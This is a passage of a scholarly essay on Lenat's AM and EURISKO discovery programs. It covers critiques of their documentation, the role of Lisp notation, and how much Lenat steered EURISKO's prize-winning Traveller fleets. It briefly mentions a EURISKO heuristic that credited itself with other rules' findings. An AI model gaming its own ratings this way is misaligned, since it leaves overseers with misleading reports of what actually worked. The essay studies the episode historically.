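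The discrepancies may have an innocent explanation. Miller attributed most of them to Lenat's "rather over-fanciful" translation of Lisp code into English. Someone turning a long block of merged code into a few readable sentences could easily leave out a small test that seemed too obvious to mention. If so, Lenat was not hiding anything, but readers still needed the source code, which resurfaced only in 2023, to find out which version of the rule AM had.

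Miller raised a related point about equality. AM began with equality as an explicit concept and reached numbers by loosening it. Lenat reported that when he removed the concept from the starting set, AM did not rediscover it. But many of the heuristics also checked whether two objects were the same, without using that concept. Miller thought it perfectly sensible to build such a basic ability into the rules, but found it strange that Lenat never discussed it. This affects what the experiment shows, because AM's rules could still test for equality after Lenat removed the concept.

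### Whether Lenat fitted the rules to the results

Ritchie and Hanna also suggested that Lenat had designed the starting concepts and heuristics to produce the behaviour AM later showed. Miller reports that Lenat strongly denied this in 1981. Lenat said he had designed almost all the concepts and their heuristics before writing any of the program, and had later changed virtually none of them. AM had also missed some discoveries he expected and made several he did not expect. Miller accepted this and concluded that Lenat had not specially chosen the rules or the concepts to get a given performance.

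Miller probably accepted this defence too quickly. The missed discoveries count against the idea that Lenat adjusted AM until it produced everything he wanted. The claim about when the rules were written is weaker, because someone can aim rules at a target before writing any code. Lenat knew which concepts elementary mathematics leads to, and the thesis illustrates the method by starting from prime numbers and working backwards to the heuristics that would find them. Rules chosen this way would need very little adjustment later. The only evidence for the timing was Lenat's recollection. He also said that he kept moving the rules for suggesting tasks, so he reorganised parts of the program as he went, though moving a rule does not change what it recommends.

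### What the dispute settled

The exchange showed that nobody could rebuild AM from the thesis alone. In his answers, Lenat supplied facts that a rebuilder would have needed and that two careful readers had been unable to confirm, including the second pass through the rules and which rules shared code. He also admitted that he had not described the rules adequately, and Miller could find no listed rule behind one of AM's important steps.

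The critique did not show that AM's results were false. The critics had no code to run and offered no evidence that the printed output was invented. A program can do everything its author reports even if his description of it has gaps, and most of the gaps that Lenat filled turned out to have ordinary explanations.

Miller credits Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, with noticing that the printed examples Lenat labelled as Goldbach's conjecture show only that every even number is the sum of some number of primes. That is trivial, because 2 is prime and any even number is a sum of 2s. For example, 6 is 2 + 2 + 2. Goldbach's conjecture is hard because it allows only two primes. Miller thought that AM could very easily have formed the real conjecture by the same means and may have done so in other runs. He may well be right, but the evidence would then be in runs that Lenat did not print.

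Several people who looked back on AM thought the lack of follow-up was the larger problem. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, assessed AM in *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987), a post to AIList, an electronic discussion forum for AI researchers. He called AM a success for its "interesting and novel behavior" but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the studies needed to find out why it worked and why it stopped. By then Lenat had offered different explanations in different papers, stressing first the heuristics, then the way the program represented concepts, and finally its lack of everyday knowledge. Dietterich thought nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations.

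Miller describes two of Lenat's experiments in which AM no longer took the top task from its agenda. When it picked at random from the top twenty tasks, it made interesting discoveries about three times more slowly. When it picked at random from the whole agenda, it got lost. These results suggest that the task ratings were useful, because AM did worse when it ignored them. But the experiments tested only the order in which AM did its tasks. They don't show how much the individual heuristics contributed once AM had chosen a task, which was the part of the program that Ritchie and Hanna had found hardest to follow.

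It would be unfair to call Lenat unusually careless by the standards of his field. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems "something of a novelty" in AI research. Most projects got brief attention for a handful of examples before their researchers moved on. AM attracted such a detailed critique partly because Lenat had published so much about it. His thesis gave outsiders enough detail to catch the inconsistencies, which a short paper with a good printout would not have done.

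Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, noted that very little later work had built on AM, despite the attention it received, and that others had found its behaviour difficult to replicate or extend. The rules missing from the published account are unlikely to be the whole reason, since Lenat himself had trouble getting AM to go further. But because of these gaps, someone who failed to reproduce AM could not tell whether the method was weak or the description incomplete.

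Dietterich was running his own test in 1987. He suspected that AM's ways of building new concepts led to so many interesting ones that the heuristics were not important. If he was right, Lenat and the critics had spent years arguing about the description of heuristics that made little difference to what AM found.

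## The view that the notation did much of the work

By 1983, Lenat himself suspected something similar. He thought AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the language in which he had written its concepts, and less to its heuristics than he had first believed. He developed this account with Brown, and it led them to ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such a program finds.

### How AM changed its definitions

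Each AM concept was defined by a single piece of Lisp code that tested whether an object was an example of the concept. Mathematicians call such a test a characteristic function. To make a new concept, AM edited one of these tests or combined several, and then investigated the objects that passed the new test.

Lenat illustrates this with SetOfSets, the concept of a set whose elements are all sets themselves. Its definition looked something like this:

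```
λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s)
           (EVERY s (Defn Set)))
```

The λ (s) at the start names the input s. The first condition looks up the test for being a set and applies it to s. The second applies the same test to every element of s, and AND requires both conditions to hold. So {{a, b}, {c}} passes, but {a, {c}} fails because a is not a set.

If AM had the task of generalizing SetOfSets, it could replace Set with List:

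```
λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn List) s)
           (EVERY s (Defn List)))
```

This test accepts any list whose elements are all lists, such as ((a b a) (c)). AM treated the new code as defining a concept similar to SetOfSets but more general, without working out what the code meant. It made a record for the concept and might later look for examples and conjectures. In this case the new concept was a good one, because lists of lists are useful. A table, for instance, is a list of rows, and each row is a list of entries.

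Other small edits to the same code also produce meaningful concepts. Set appears twice. Replacing only the first with List gives lists of sets, and replacing only the second gives sets of lists. Changing "every" to "some" gives sets that have at least one set as an element. Deleting the second condition gives the concept of a set again, which is meaningful but not new. Someone could make all of these changes without knowing any mathematics.

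AM's route to numbers began with an edit of this kind, when it removed one check from the test for equal sets.

Lenat attributed this to how closely Lisp is related to mathematics. He thanked John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and the logician Alonzo Church, whose notation for functions supplied the λ. Common mathematical functions are very short in Lisp, and a search guided by little knowledge of the subject mostly finds short expressions. Suppose that each position in an expression can hold any of ten symbols. There are then 100,000 expressions five symbols long, so a blind search has a reasonable chance of finding a particular one. There are 10²⁰ expressions twenty symbols long, far too many for a blind search. AM did much better than a blind search because it edited concepts that were already useful, but short expressions were still easier to find for the same reason. Lenat concluded that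 AM had been exploring "small Lisp predicates" rather than mathematical concepts.

Lenat also helped AM by giving it the bag, or multiset. Factorization shows why he called bags the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic. The prime factors of 12 are 2, 2 and 3. As a set these would be {2, 3}, which is also the set of prime factors of 6. As lists, (2 2 3), (2 3 2) and (3 2 2) would count as three different factorizations. A bag keeps repeats but ignores order, so each number above 1 has exactly one bag of primes and no two numbers share one. With only sets and lists, AM could hardly have come across unique factorization so neatly. Lenat warned more generally that a well-developed field already has a notation that suits it, and that a program that starts with that notation will give a misleading impression of how discovery works.

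### Why AM ran down

As AM built new concepts out of earlier ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The same edits now changed only a small part of a long program, and fewer of them produced anything useful. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson, for Johnson's Alicia Patterson Foundation article, that AM's hit rate fell from 62.5% to less than 10% after about 200 discoveries. The program started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even, which don't exist, and concepts with only one example. The 62.5% probably counts both good and acceptable concepts as hits, because Lenat's thesis gave a combined total of 125, which is 62.5% of 200.

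Lenat had first blamed the heuristics. He tested this by giving AM some new ones, and the hit rate rose only slightly. That result fits the notation account fairly well, because better guidance can't help much if hardly any of the available edits make sense. It is a weak test, though, since he may have added the wrong heuristics.

The length of the definitions can't be the whole explanation either. "Odd and even" is a short definition if the code can refer to Odd and Even by name, as the code for SetOfSets refers to Set. If AM had always done this, its definitions would have stayed short, and Lenat does not explain why they didn't. Some of the bad concepts may have had short definitions and still been worthless, because AM had used up the good combinations of what it had.

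Lenat listed four possible remedies: new ways of editing and combining definitions, new heuristics, a different notation that would make the definitions short again, and a human expert working alongside the program. He came to think the last two were the most powerful, but did not consider changing the notation until 1979, three years into the EURISKO project.

### Why the method failed on heuristics

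The notation account also explains why heuristics did so badly at editing each other. Lisp has a special relationship with mathematics but not with heuristics. AM's editing methods worked well on pieces of code about two lines long, but changing part of a page-long IF or THEN block almost always produced a useless or harmful rule.

Lenat divided these blocks into slots by looking for things that many heuristics did. Many printed something just before they finished, for example, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands into it. He also shortened the commands, because the slot's definition could hold the details they had in common. He did the same for other kinds of test and action until no general IF or THEN slot remained. This reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

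The slots also gave EURISKO information about the code inside them. For instance, code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts always consisted of calls that created new units, usually by copying an existing unit with some changes, and it took about ten seconds per unit. EURISKO could therefore make changes that fitted the code's purpose. Similarly, when it worked on ordinary Lisp programs, it succeeded only with functions that Lenat had divided into slots in this way.

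Lenat writes that EURISKO then began to produce a high percentage of good heuristics, but he gives no before-and-after figures. The change also took six years, during which he altered much else about the program. His experience supports the notation account but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from shorter code.

Lenat gave similar explanations for results in other domains. In chip design, his team first described devices in a language with verbs for placing materials side by side and applying electric fields, and nouns for different kinds of region. EURISKO quickly produced several well-known devices, including a standard type of transistor, because they were "short sentences in the language we had defined". In Traveller, EURISKO compared the two fleets after each simulated battle and proposed design rules that would favour the winner. Lenat said that this involved no new technique,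 and that its apparent power came from a way of writing rules that suited rules in general, design rules in particular, and Traveller ships most of all.

### Whether random changes would have done as well

If AM's success came mostly from its notation, random changes to well-chosen short programs should produce useful concepts nearly as often as AM did with its heuristics. One could test this by keeping AM's starting concepts and editing operations, choosing the edits at random, and asking someone to judge the results without telling them which version of the program produced each one. Lenat's 1983 paper reports no such test. The experiments in his thesis that randomized the choice of tasks did not change how AM made concepts.

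In a 1986 memo, Haase wrote that AM's first definition of multiplication was only one syntactic step from its starting point and that Divisors was only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He did not report running this search. AM started with 115 concepts, so an operation that combines any two of them has about 13,000 possible results. A program could easily go through all of these, so multiplication looks easy to find by brute force. But if the next round can combine any two of those results, it has about 175 million possibilities. Even with only 100 options at each step, a search five steps deep would have to consider ten billion candidates, so Divisors does not look easy to find this way.

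The program would also have to pick out the useful results. Lenat reports that many of EURISKO's new concepts were equivalent to ones it already had. In mathematics, new functions often gave the same output for every input, returned their input unchanged, or closely matched the function they came from. This happened so often that EURISKO made a new kind of slot for each of the three cases. Edits to short Lisp programs may rarely produce nonsense, but they often produce nothing new, so even with a very good notation the heuristics still had to filter the results.

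Some evidence also counts against the view. In Lenat's simulation of evolution, guided mutations did much better than random ones. In chip design, after moving to a higher-level description of the devices, his team began with systematic searches. They mainly learned how large the search space was, though they also found a compact design for a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. When they went back to heuristics, rules about symmetry led almost immediately to the device that computes NAND and OR together. Lenat put the rate of interesting devices at about one in 500 plausible candidates, so the notation was not making good results easy to find the way it did for AM. But he does not say how many designs each method tried, so nobody can work out how much the heuristics helped.

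A defender of the notation view could reply that random changes failed in these cases because the notation was poor. This reply is circular in the way Lenat admitted, because a natural notation was one of the criteria he had drawn from his own successes and failures. If a high hit rate is the only sign of a natural notation, the claim that natural notations cause high hit rates cannot be shown false. To test the claim, someone would have to judge the notation before the run, perhaps by counting the symbols needed to write down concepts that experts already value, and then predict the hit rate in a new domain. Lenat's line counts are a start, because one can count lines without knowing how well the program did.

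### Whether a good notation counts as human help

Designing a notation can be a way of guiding a program. Lenat wrote that he had built links to the subject into his new language for heuristics, "partly by design and partly by evolution", and he spent years revising the language while watching what EURISKO produced. Someone who arranges a notation so that good ideas are one edit away has already done part of the search. Observers of an unattended run would not see this help, because it would have come before the run began.

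The opposing answer is that every searcher, human or machine, needs a good notation. Long multiplication is easy with Arabic numerals and awkward with Roman ones. Mathematicians who use algebra still get credit for their discoveries, even though other people invented the symbols. A program with a bad notation would fail for reasons that have little to do with its heuristics, so giving it a good one makes the test fair.

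This answer is convincing for a general notation but less so for one fitted to the problem. McCarthy designed Lisp long before AM existed, so he can't have arranged it to help AM find primes. Lenat, however, revised the slots after seeing EURISKO's results, and by his own account the notation for Traveller rules suited that game in particular. A person deserves more of the credit the more closely they fit the notation to a problem after seeing what works. By this standard AM has a stronger claim to credit than EURISKO, although the bags count against it. EURISKO did make some of its own slots, which counts in its favour, but Lenat does not report how much these improved its hit rate.

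### Haase's cycle of vocabularies

Human researchers also change their notation as they work, and Haase thought this was the important part of discovery. He had studied the reports on both programs, talked with Lenat, spent some hours using EURISKO at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and begun rebuilding it as Cyrano. He considered Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. After the first round of discoveries, a program works with concepts it has made itself, and a good starting notation won't help for long if those concepts are bad building blocks.

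Haase described discovery as a cycle. The program experiments with its current concepts and operations, finds a regularity, and defines a new concept to capture it, which it can use in the next round. For instance, if some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one of AM's rules made the overlap a new concept. AM could then apply the same rule to that concept. Haase therefore gave AM little credit for producing multiplication and Divisors. He thought its real achievements were defining numbers, and defining primes and identifying them as interesting.

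The cycle stops if the program makes concepts that it can't use to make more. Haase thought this had happened with Canonize, an operation AM used only once, to get from sets to numbers. Canonize looked only for a few simple changes to a list, such as reordering, adding or deleting elements. AM never recorded the more general fact that "same size" sorts lists into classes, one for each size. It treated numbers as objects without any such structure, so Canonize had nothing to work on. A more general version might have sorted the numbers themselves into classes, for example by their remainder after division by 12, as on a clock.

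Lenat and Haase therefore disagree about what it would have taken to keep AM going. If Lenat was right, AM's hit rate should have fallen gradually as its definitions got longer, and rewriting them more briefly should have restored it. Haase's account implies that shorter definitions would not have been enough, because AM would still have had no way to repeat the step that led to numbers. The two hit rates Johnson gives don't show whether the decline was gradual or sudden, so they can't settle the disagreement.

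On Haase's account, AM's rules deserve more of the credit than they do on Lenat's, because they extend the vocabulary. But Lenat wrote the Canonize rule, which worked only once, at the most important moment of the run. This makes it look a lot like a rule written for that moment, even if Lenat had no such intention.

### When a new concept deserves credit

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that current AI systems search well within a vocabulary that people give them but rarely add to it. They use AM as a warning for judging such systems because, on their reading of Lenat and Brown, much of AM's apparent fertility was an artifact of the encoding. They therefore want an ablation test before anyone credits a system with a new concept, and they do not accept an observer's impression of novelty as evidence.

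They propose two conditions for a new concept, which they apply to a whole family of tasks. The first is that the concept must pay for itself:

length of the concept's definition + total length of the solutions with it < total length of the solutions without it

Each solution here is the shortest one the program can find within a fixed search budget. A concept that takes ten lines to define and saves three lines in each of five later solutions would meet the first condition, because it saves fifteen lines, more than its definition takes. It must also make some tasks solvable within the budget that were not solvable before.

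The two conditions do not fit together well as written. Cao and Yang count a task with no solution as having infinite length. If the concept makes even one such task solvable, the total without it was infinite, so any finite total with it will be smaller and the first condition no longer measures any saving. Later in the paper they give a more useful version, in which the conditions are alternatives and a concept can also qualify if removing it makes the system perform worse.

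One could apply this test to AM by deleting Numbers after AM had defined it and checking whether the program still reached primes in the same time. Someone would first have to choose the tasks, since a discovery program has no set problems to solve. AM's later concepts might well fail the test. Their definitions grew to half a page, which suggests that the earlier concepts did little to shorten later definitions.

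Deleting a concept shows whether it was useful to the program, but not how the program came to have it. If Lisp put Numbers within one or two edits of AM's starting concepts, the heuristics might have contributed very little to its discovery, even though deleting it would still do a lot of damage. Cao and Yang describe AM's changes to its programs as random, which goes further than Lenat, who always said that heuristics guided them. They report no experiment that tests this. Testing it would require a different ablation that keeps the notation and scrambles the heuristics.

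## How far a person steered the programs

Even an ablation of that kind would not show whether the heuristics were Lenat's or EURISKO's. Lenat deleted some of EURISKO's rules between runs and raised the ratings of others, so which rules lasted depended on him as well as on the program. He describes this most fully for the Traveller contests of 1981 and 1982, EURISKO's most famous success.

### The design problem

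Game Designers' Workshop, which published Traveller, called the contest Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. The player first designed the ships, weighing armour against agility and weapons against fuel, and then combined them into a fleet that met certain requirements, such as having some ships that could take on and process fuel. The rules were more than a hundred pages long.

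Lenat estimated that designing a ship involved about 50 choices, with around ten options for each. That makes about 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different designs. Nobody could try every fleet, but testing one was fairly easy because the fighting took little tactical skill, so the designs mostly decided who won, and EURISKO could simulate a battle in 2 to 30 minutes.

Lenat and his colleagues entered 146 new units into EURISKO by hand. Most described weapons, kinds of damage and other parts of the game. Three were heuristics for managing a simulated battle, which checked whether it had ended, tried to predict the winner, and looked for endless loops. EURISKO could stop a battle early and declare a winner if one side's advantage kept growing, or declare a draw if neither side's strength changed much for several rounds.

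He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Each was fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one enormous gun. The game's designers had modelled the problem with linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best mix under given limits, and concluded that about twenty giant ships were best. Most entrants brought similar fleets.

### How EURISKO learned from battles

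Lenat started the work by pointing at the topic "Games" with a cursor. One of the new units, for playing out a fleet battle, had no examples yet, so a general heuristic led EURISKO to look for some. To make an example, EURISKO had to design two fleets and simulate a battle between them.

At first it changed the fleets at random, altering the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and threw out any fleet that broke the rules. After each battle it tried to learn why the winner had won:

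1. It listed the differences between the two fleets.
2. It wrote several general design rules, each of which would be enough to favour the winner.
3. It checked these rules against its records of earlier battles.
4. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one of the rules and broke the others, and made them fight.

If the winning fleet had both more ships and thicker armour, that battle alone couldn't show which of the two mattered. To test this, a fleet with many thinly armoured ships could fight one with a few thickly armoured ships. Sometimes the results went in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. EURISKO then kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth a little, and tried a very different design.

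EURISKO soon found that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour all helped, and it used these rules to limit its later changes. Large numbers of small missile weapons gradually replaced the huge guns. Johnson's article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation reports about 10,000 battles over several weeks.

In principle, this loop doesn't need a person, because the simulator determines which fleet is better. It is therefore good evidence that EURISKO could do some of the judging itself. But Lenat, not the simulator, judged the rules that EURISKO drew from those fleets.

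### The 1981 contest

A mailing-list thread from 1995, Munn, Clark and colleagues, in *HG Starships*, includes a listing of the winning fleet. It had six classes of ship:

| Class | Number | Tons each | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Slow, heavily armoured missile ship for the main battle line |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Tanker or tender |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Unclear; carried one of the fleet's few big guns |
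| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Destroying enemy lifeboats |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Lifeboat that enemies could hardly hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Small fighter |

The purposes are partly guesses that players made much later. *Note to Self* (2025), a post on a hobby blog, counts 89 of the 96 ships as hollowed-out asteroids, which made cheap hulls.

In *Eurisko and TCS*, a thread on a Traveller players' forum, Pete tried to establish which rules applied. Another player quoted the 1981 conditions, which limit each squadron to 200 pilots and don't specify a number of ships. Lenat says the limit was 100 ships. If he was wrong, 96 ships may not have been as close to the maximum as his rule about nearly extreme designs suggests.

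The tournament took place in San Mateo, California, over the 4 July weekend, with six knockout rounds. Lenat describes a typical battle against about twenty large ships. In the first exchange of fire EURISKO's side lost 15 ships and sank 5, but the enemy lost a larger share of its fleet, 25% against 16%. After the second exchange EURISKO had 70 ships left and the enemy had 11. After two more they had 46 and 1, and the fifth exchange finished the enemy.

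The second opponent did some calculations and resigned before firing a shot. Later opponents resigned during the first or second round of combat. The contests usually took two to four hours, but most of EURISKO's took a few minutes.

The final was different because the opponent had also built heavily armoured ships with few large weapons. He had no very fast ship and nothing that could hit one. Lenat pointed out that if EURISKO's side started losing, it could leave its one fast ship in front, withdraw and repair the others, and effectively restart the battle as often as necessary. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered without a fight.

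*Note to Self* lists two other national Trillion Credit Squadron contests that year, in New Jersey and Wisconsin. Other people won them, and there was no play-off between the three winners.

### The 1982 redesign

The organisers then changed the rules. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) contains an early version of the changes. Under the 1981 rules, missiles weighed nothing and never ran out, and some games had lasted over 400 turns without a result. Housman proposed to limit the supply of missiles, give every shot at least a small chance of hitting, and drop repairs from tournament play. Lenat confirms that the organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost useless.

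A copy of Housman's draft in Lenat's directory at Stanford's AI laboratory is dated 4 February 1982. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the contest. He said that a week would not have been long enough for EURISKO to settle on a winning fleet in 1981, but that it was enough in 1982 because many of the general heuristics the program had learned still applied. That may be right, but the draft gave him about five months' notice of the likely changes. The 1983 paper doesn't mention the draft, so it is unclear whether he used it to prepare.

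The new fleet, mostly fast ships without armour, won at the University of Maryland. Other players jeered at it, partly because it still had no large weapons even though the new rules had made them much cheaper. The opponent in the final again resigned without firing a shot, this time because of some specialised offensive ships.

Much less is known about this fleet. *Note to Self* reports finding no list of its ships, and Pete couldn't find one either. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat mentions a ship that sank itself when damaged so it wouldn't slow the rest down. A player in Pete's thread objects that the published rules didn't provide for this, and Pete suspects that a referee allowed it on the day.

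### What Lenat did

Lenat's 1983 paper is unusually open about his own part in the Traveller work. He and his colleagues made choices at every stage:

| Stage | What they did | What this could change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Picked a game with a huge, little-explored range of designs and simple tactics | Whether a search of this kind could succeed at all |
| Preparing EURISKO | Entered the 146 units, including three heuristics for simulations, and added two new kinds of slot | What the program could describe and test |
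| Preparing EURISKO | Supplied the starting fleet | Where the search began |
| Starting the work | Selected the Games topic | What the program spent its time on |
| Between runs | Deleted heuristics that Lenat considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked" | Which rules shaped later designs |
| Between runs | Spotted errors, and saw the value of some designs when the program had not | Which ideas survived |
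| At the tournament | Played the fleet and talked the last opponent of 1981 into surrendering | The result of the final |

Most of the preparation is unremarkable, since any program needs a problem and a description of it, and the starting fleet pointed away from the winning design. Lenat's choices between runs are harder to dismiss because they could affect everything that followed. EURISKO generally preferred heuristics with a higher Worth, so rewarding one gave it more chances to act, and deleting one ended its influence.

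He was more likely to reward rules he understood and liked, which were not necessarily the ones that won battles, than rules that worked for reasons he couldn't see. He may therefore have pushed the program towards rules that made sense to a person.

Lenat wrote that a user of EURISKO could request things but never demand them. A request went onto an agenda with a very high priority, and the program determined when to handle it. This describes only how people interacted with EURISKO while it ran, and doesn't cover changes made after a run, such as someone deleting a rule the next morning.

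People also guided EURISKO in other domains. In number theory, Lenat refined many of its discoveries by hand, for example by replacing a slow factoring method with an efficient one. In chip design, James Gibbons of Stanford, an expert on the project, decided that the program was working at too low a level of detail, and the team changed the level. Gibbons would then look for a way to build any interesting design in hardware. EURISKO produced its device for computing NAND and OR after he had redirected the search.

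### About a hundred rounds of selection

Lenat went through the results about every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run. By the time he wrote the 1983 paper, EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours on Traveller, or about 108 rounds of human selection at that rate.

Not all of these rounds came before the first win, because the 1,300 hours cover the work for both contests. Lenat (1982), an earlier paper, gives roughly 500 hours, which would be about 42 rounds. There were probably fewer separate mornings. The unit for the energy gun dates from 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament, and if the main series of battles began after that, Lenat had only about 30 mornings. Both estimates could be right, because he sometimes ran EURISKO on several machines at once, so one morning's reading could cover more than 12 machine-hours.

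These figures show how often he intervened but not how much he changed. He could have deleted one rule or twenty in a morning, and the paper does not report the number of deletions or rewards.

EURISKO could have produced every design itself while Lenat's choices determined where the search ended up. Similarly, an animal breeder doesn't create the variations in a litter, but can change a breed enormously over a hundred generations by choosing which animals reproduce.

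Comparing Lenat to a breeder makes his part look too large in one respect, because EURISKO's fleets also competed in a simulator. If EURISKO ran 10,000 battles, it ran about 90 for each of the 108 rounds of human selection, or about 240 for each of 42 rounds if all the battles came before the first win. Most of the evidence about which fleets worked therefore came from the simulator.

Lenat presents his interventions partly as a way to save time. He sometimes noticed mistakes in the design rules that he thought EURISKO would eventually have corrected, but only after wasting "inordinate amounts of time". If he was right, an unattended run would have reached similar designs more slowly. But EURISKO's ratings of its rules could be badly wrong, as with the heuristic that credited itself with other rules' findings. Left alone, the program might have spent the extra time following a bad rule with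 a high rating.

### What the 60/40 split can mean

Just after describing his morning selection, Lenat writes, "Thus the final crediting of the win should be about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO". The word "thus" suggests that the selection was a large part of why he gave himself more than half the credit. He then adds that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. If a win needs both partners, removing either one loses the whole win, so by that measure each is responsible for 100% of it. The Shapley value, one standard method for dividing credit, gives each partner the average of what it would add by joining first and by joining second. If neither can win alone, each adds nothing by joining first and the whole win by joining second, so each gets 50%.

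For this method to give 60/40, assuming the pair was certain to win, Lenat's chance of winning alone would have to be 20 percentage points higher than EURISKO's. For example, he might have had a 20% chance alone and EURISKO none. But that contradicts his statement that neither could have won alone.

The split could instead refer to effort, or to how many of the important decisions Lenat and EURISKO each made. Lenat credits EURISKO with all the new designs and with most, but not all, of the work of recognising their value. He also caught errors, prepared the problem and played the tournament. A single percentage hides these differences, and someone who cares mainly about where the ideas came from could reasonably give EURISKO much more than 40%.

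Lenat also isn't always clear about where an idea came from. By his account, the 1981 rules required players to keep part of their fleet away from the fighting to carry fuel. He says that the heuristic for using the same input twice "caused us to consider" using warships to carry the fuel, so that fresh ships could swap places with damaged ones. The word "us" leaves it unclear whether EURISKO or Lenat got from a rule about a function's inputs to a plan for fuel carriers.

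### Whether a person could have found the fleet

The best argument that Lenat didn't design the fleet is that he knew so little about the game. He reports that nobody connected with EURISKO had played it or seen it played, and that there were no practice rounds. He told Johnson that he "simply talked to people about it". The fleet he gave the program was conventional, and the game's designers had used a computer to reach much the same design. If his knowledge of Traveller had steered the search, EURISKO would probably have stayed close to twenty large ships.

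His ignorance is weaker evidence that he didn't steer the program by the end of the process. Someone who reads battle results every morning for a month learns a lot about what wins, even without playing. He could have noticed that armoured ships kept winning and rewarded rules that favoured them. He would then have been steering with knowledge from EURISKO's simulations, and his contribution would be difficult to separate from the program's.

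The other finalist of 1981 is stronger evidence that a person could find the idea. Lenat says that the second-place fleet was similar to EURISKO's but less extreme. It reached the final of a six-round tournament, and its owner presumably did not have EURISKO. The owner can't have copied Lenat's fleet, because nobody outside the project had seen it before the tournament. *Note to Self* argues that the second-place fleet would also have beaten the conventional ones.

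Housman's draft suggests that other players had similar ideas, though it is weaker evidence. He wrote that asteroid ships, or "Rocks", had won the 1981 tournaments and that the nuclear missile was the best weapon, but *Note to Self* says the other two winners had conventional fleets. Housman wrote much closer to the events and ran tournament games himself, so his account probably deserves more weight, although he doesn't name the winning fleets.

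He also says that most of EURISKO's ships carried one laser only to absorb damage, a trick that exploited the odd way the game treated hits on weapons. Housman complains that designers commonly bought a single group of many weapons for much the same reason. Some of them may have learned this from Lenat, since the game's journal had published his fleet by then. Munn and colleagues include a player who had read that article and reports that it called the fleet the "most unique" one without saying that a computer had designed it.

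A player in Pete's thread guesses from Lenat's article that Lenat, not EURISKO, thought of using drop tanks, which are external fuel tanks that a ship can discard. The idea mattered because none of the fleet's ships could make an interstellar jump without them.

All this makes the discovery less extraordinary and weakens the claim that the design was beyond human players, but the discovery still has some value. EURISKO and Lenat started from the conventional design and reached a better one that most human entrants missed. They also made it more extreme than the other finalist's design and added the lifeboat, which decided the final.

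### What the tournament tested

A player is unlikely to win six knockout rounds by luck alone. With an even chance in each round, a player would do so once in 64 tries, and would win two such tournaments in a row once in 4,096. Several opponents also resigned almost at once, so both fleets were probably very good.

But the tournament tested Lenat and EURISKO together, so more wins would not show how much each contributed. It is also uncertain whether the 1981 fleet would have beaten its most similar opponent, because the two never fought. Pete thought a referee should ideally have disallowed the lifeboat tactic and let the fleets fight, and that Lenat might still have won.

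Two comparisons would have helped show how much EURISKO's heuristics contributed. Lenat could have used the simulator himself, changing fleets by hand and keeping the ones that won, or he could have tried a simple program that made random changes and kept each winner without forming any rules. He argued that random sampling was unlikely to work in such a large space. That is true of trying unrelated designs, but less obviously true of making small changes to a fleet that already wins. If either method had produced a similar fleet, much of the success credited to EURISKO's heuristics would have been due to the simulator.

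### The user's part in AM

Lenat originally wanted to avoid this kind of uncertainty. Before AM he had written a program called Beings, in which about a hundred small expert modules worked together to write other programs. He first wrote out the exchange between modules that would produce one particular program, then gave each module the facts it needed for its part. Beings wrote that program perfectly and could do nothing else. He told Johnson that knowing exactly where you want to go "makes it too easy to get there".

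Lenat planned to write down AM's knowledge in advance, start the program and leave it alone. "We won't add to it or do anything to it", he said. His later papers show that people still had a part in AM's runs. When AM looked up a value, it could ask the user questions, sometimes up to a set limit. Both AM and EURISKO contained a lot of code for naming concepts, but the names were mostly dull combinations of old ones, and Lenat says that the programs often asked a person for something more evocative.

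Naming a concept is a much smaller intervention than deleting rules. A name doesn't change the concept's definition, but it can change what people do with the concept. Lenat thought names were psychologically important because humans could draw on metaphors and images that the programs didn't have. Someone who sees "Numbers" instead of a made-up label knows at once which results to watch for.

Lenat wrote in his thesis that AM and a human together could sometimes produce better research than either could alone. The work on numbers with unusually many divisors fits this description. AM's rule about extreme outputs picked out the numbers, and people then worked out the mathematics.

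Lenat supports the point with two older examples. The computer scientist Herbert Gelernter thought of a new proof about isosceles triangles while explaining in a lecture how his geometry program might prove the theorem. The researchers Guard and Eastman noticed that an intermediate step in the output of SAM, a theorem-proving program, was a significant result in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. Mathematicians know it as SAM's lemma.

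### Langley's list of human roles

Pat Langley, another researcher on machine discovery, later treated this sort of help as normal. In *The Computational Support of Scientific Discovery* (2000), he identified five points at which people influence a discovery program. They formulate the problem, choose how to represent it, prepare the data, adjust and run the program, and select and interpret its output.

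His own program BACON is a simple example. It looked for laws in tables of numbers using rules that, as Lenat noted in 1983, were meant to work in almost any subject. It tried dividing one quantity by another if they rose together, and multiplying them if one rose while the other fell. BACON used these rules to rediscover Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit it (P).

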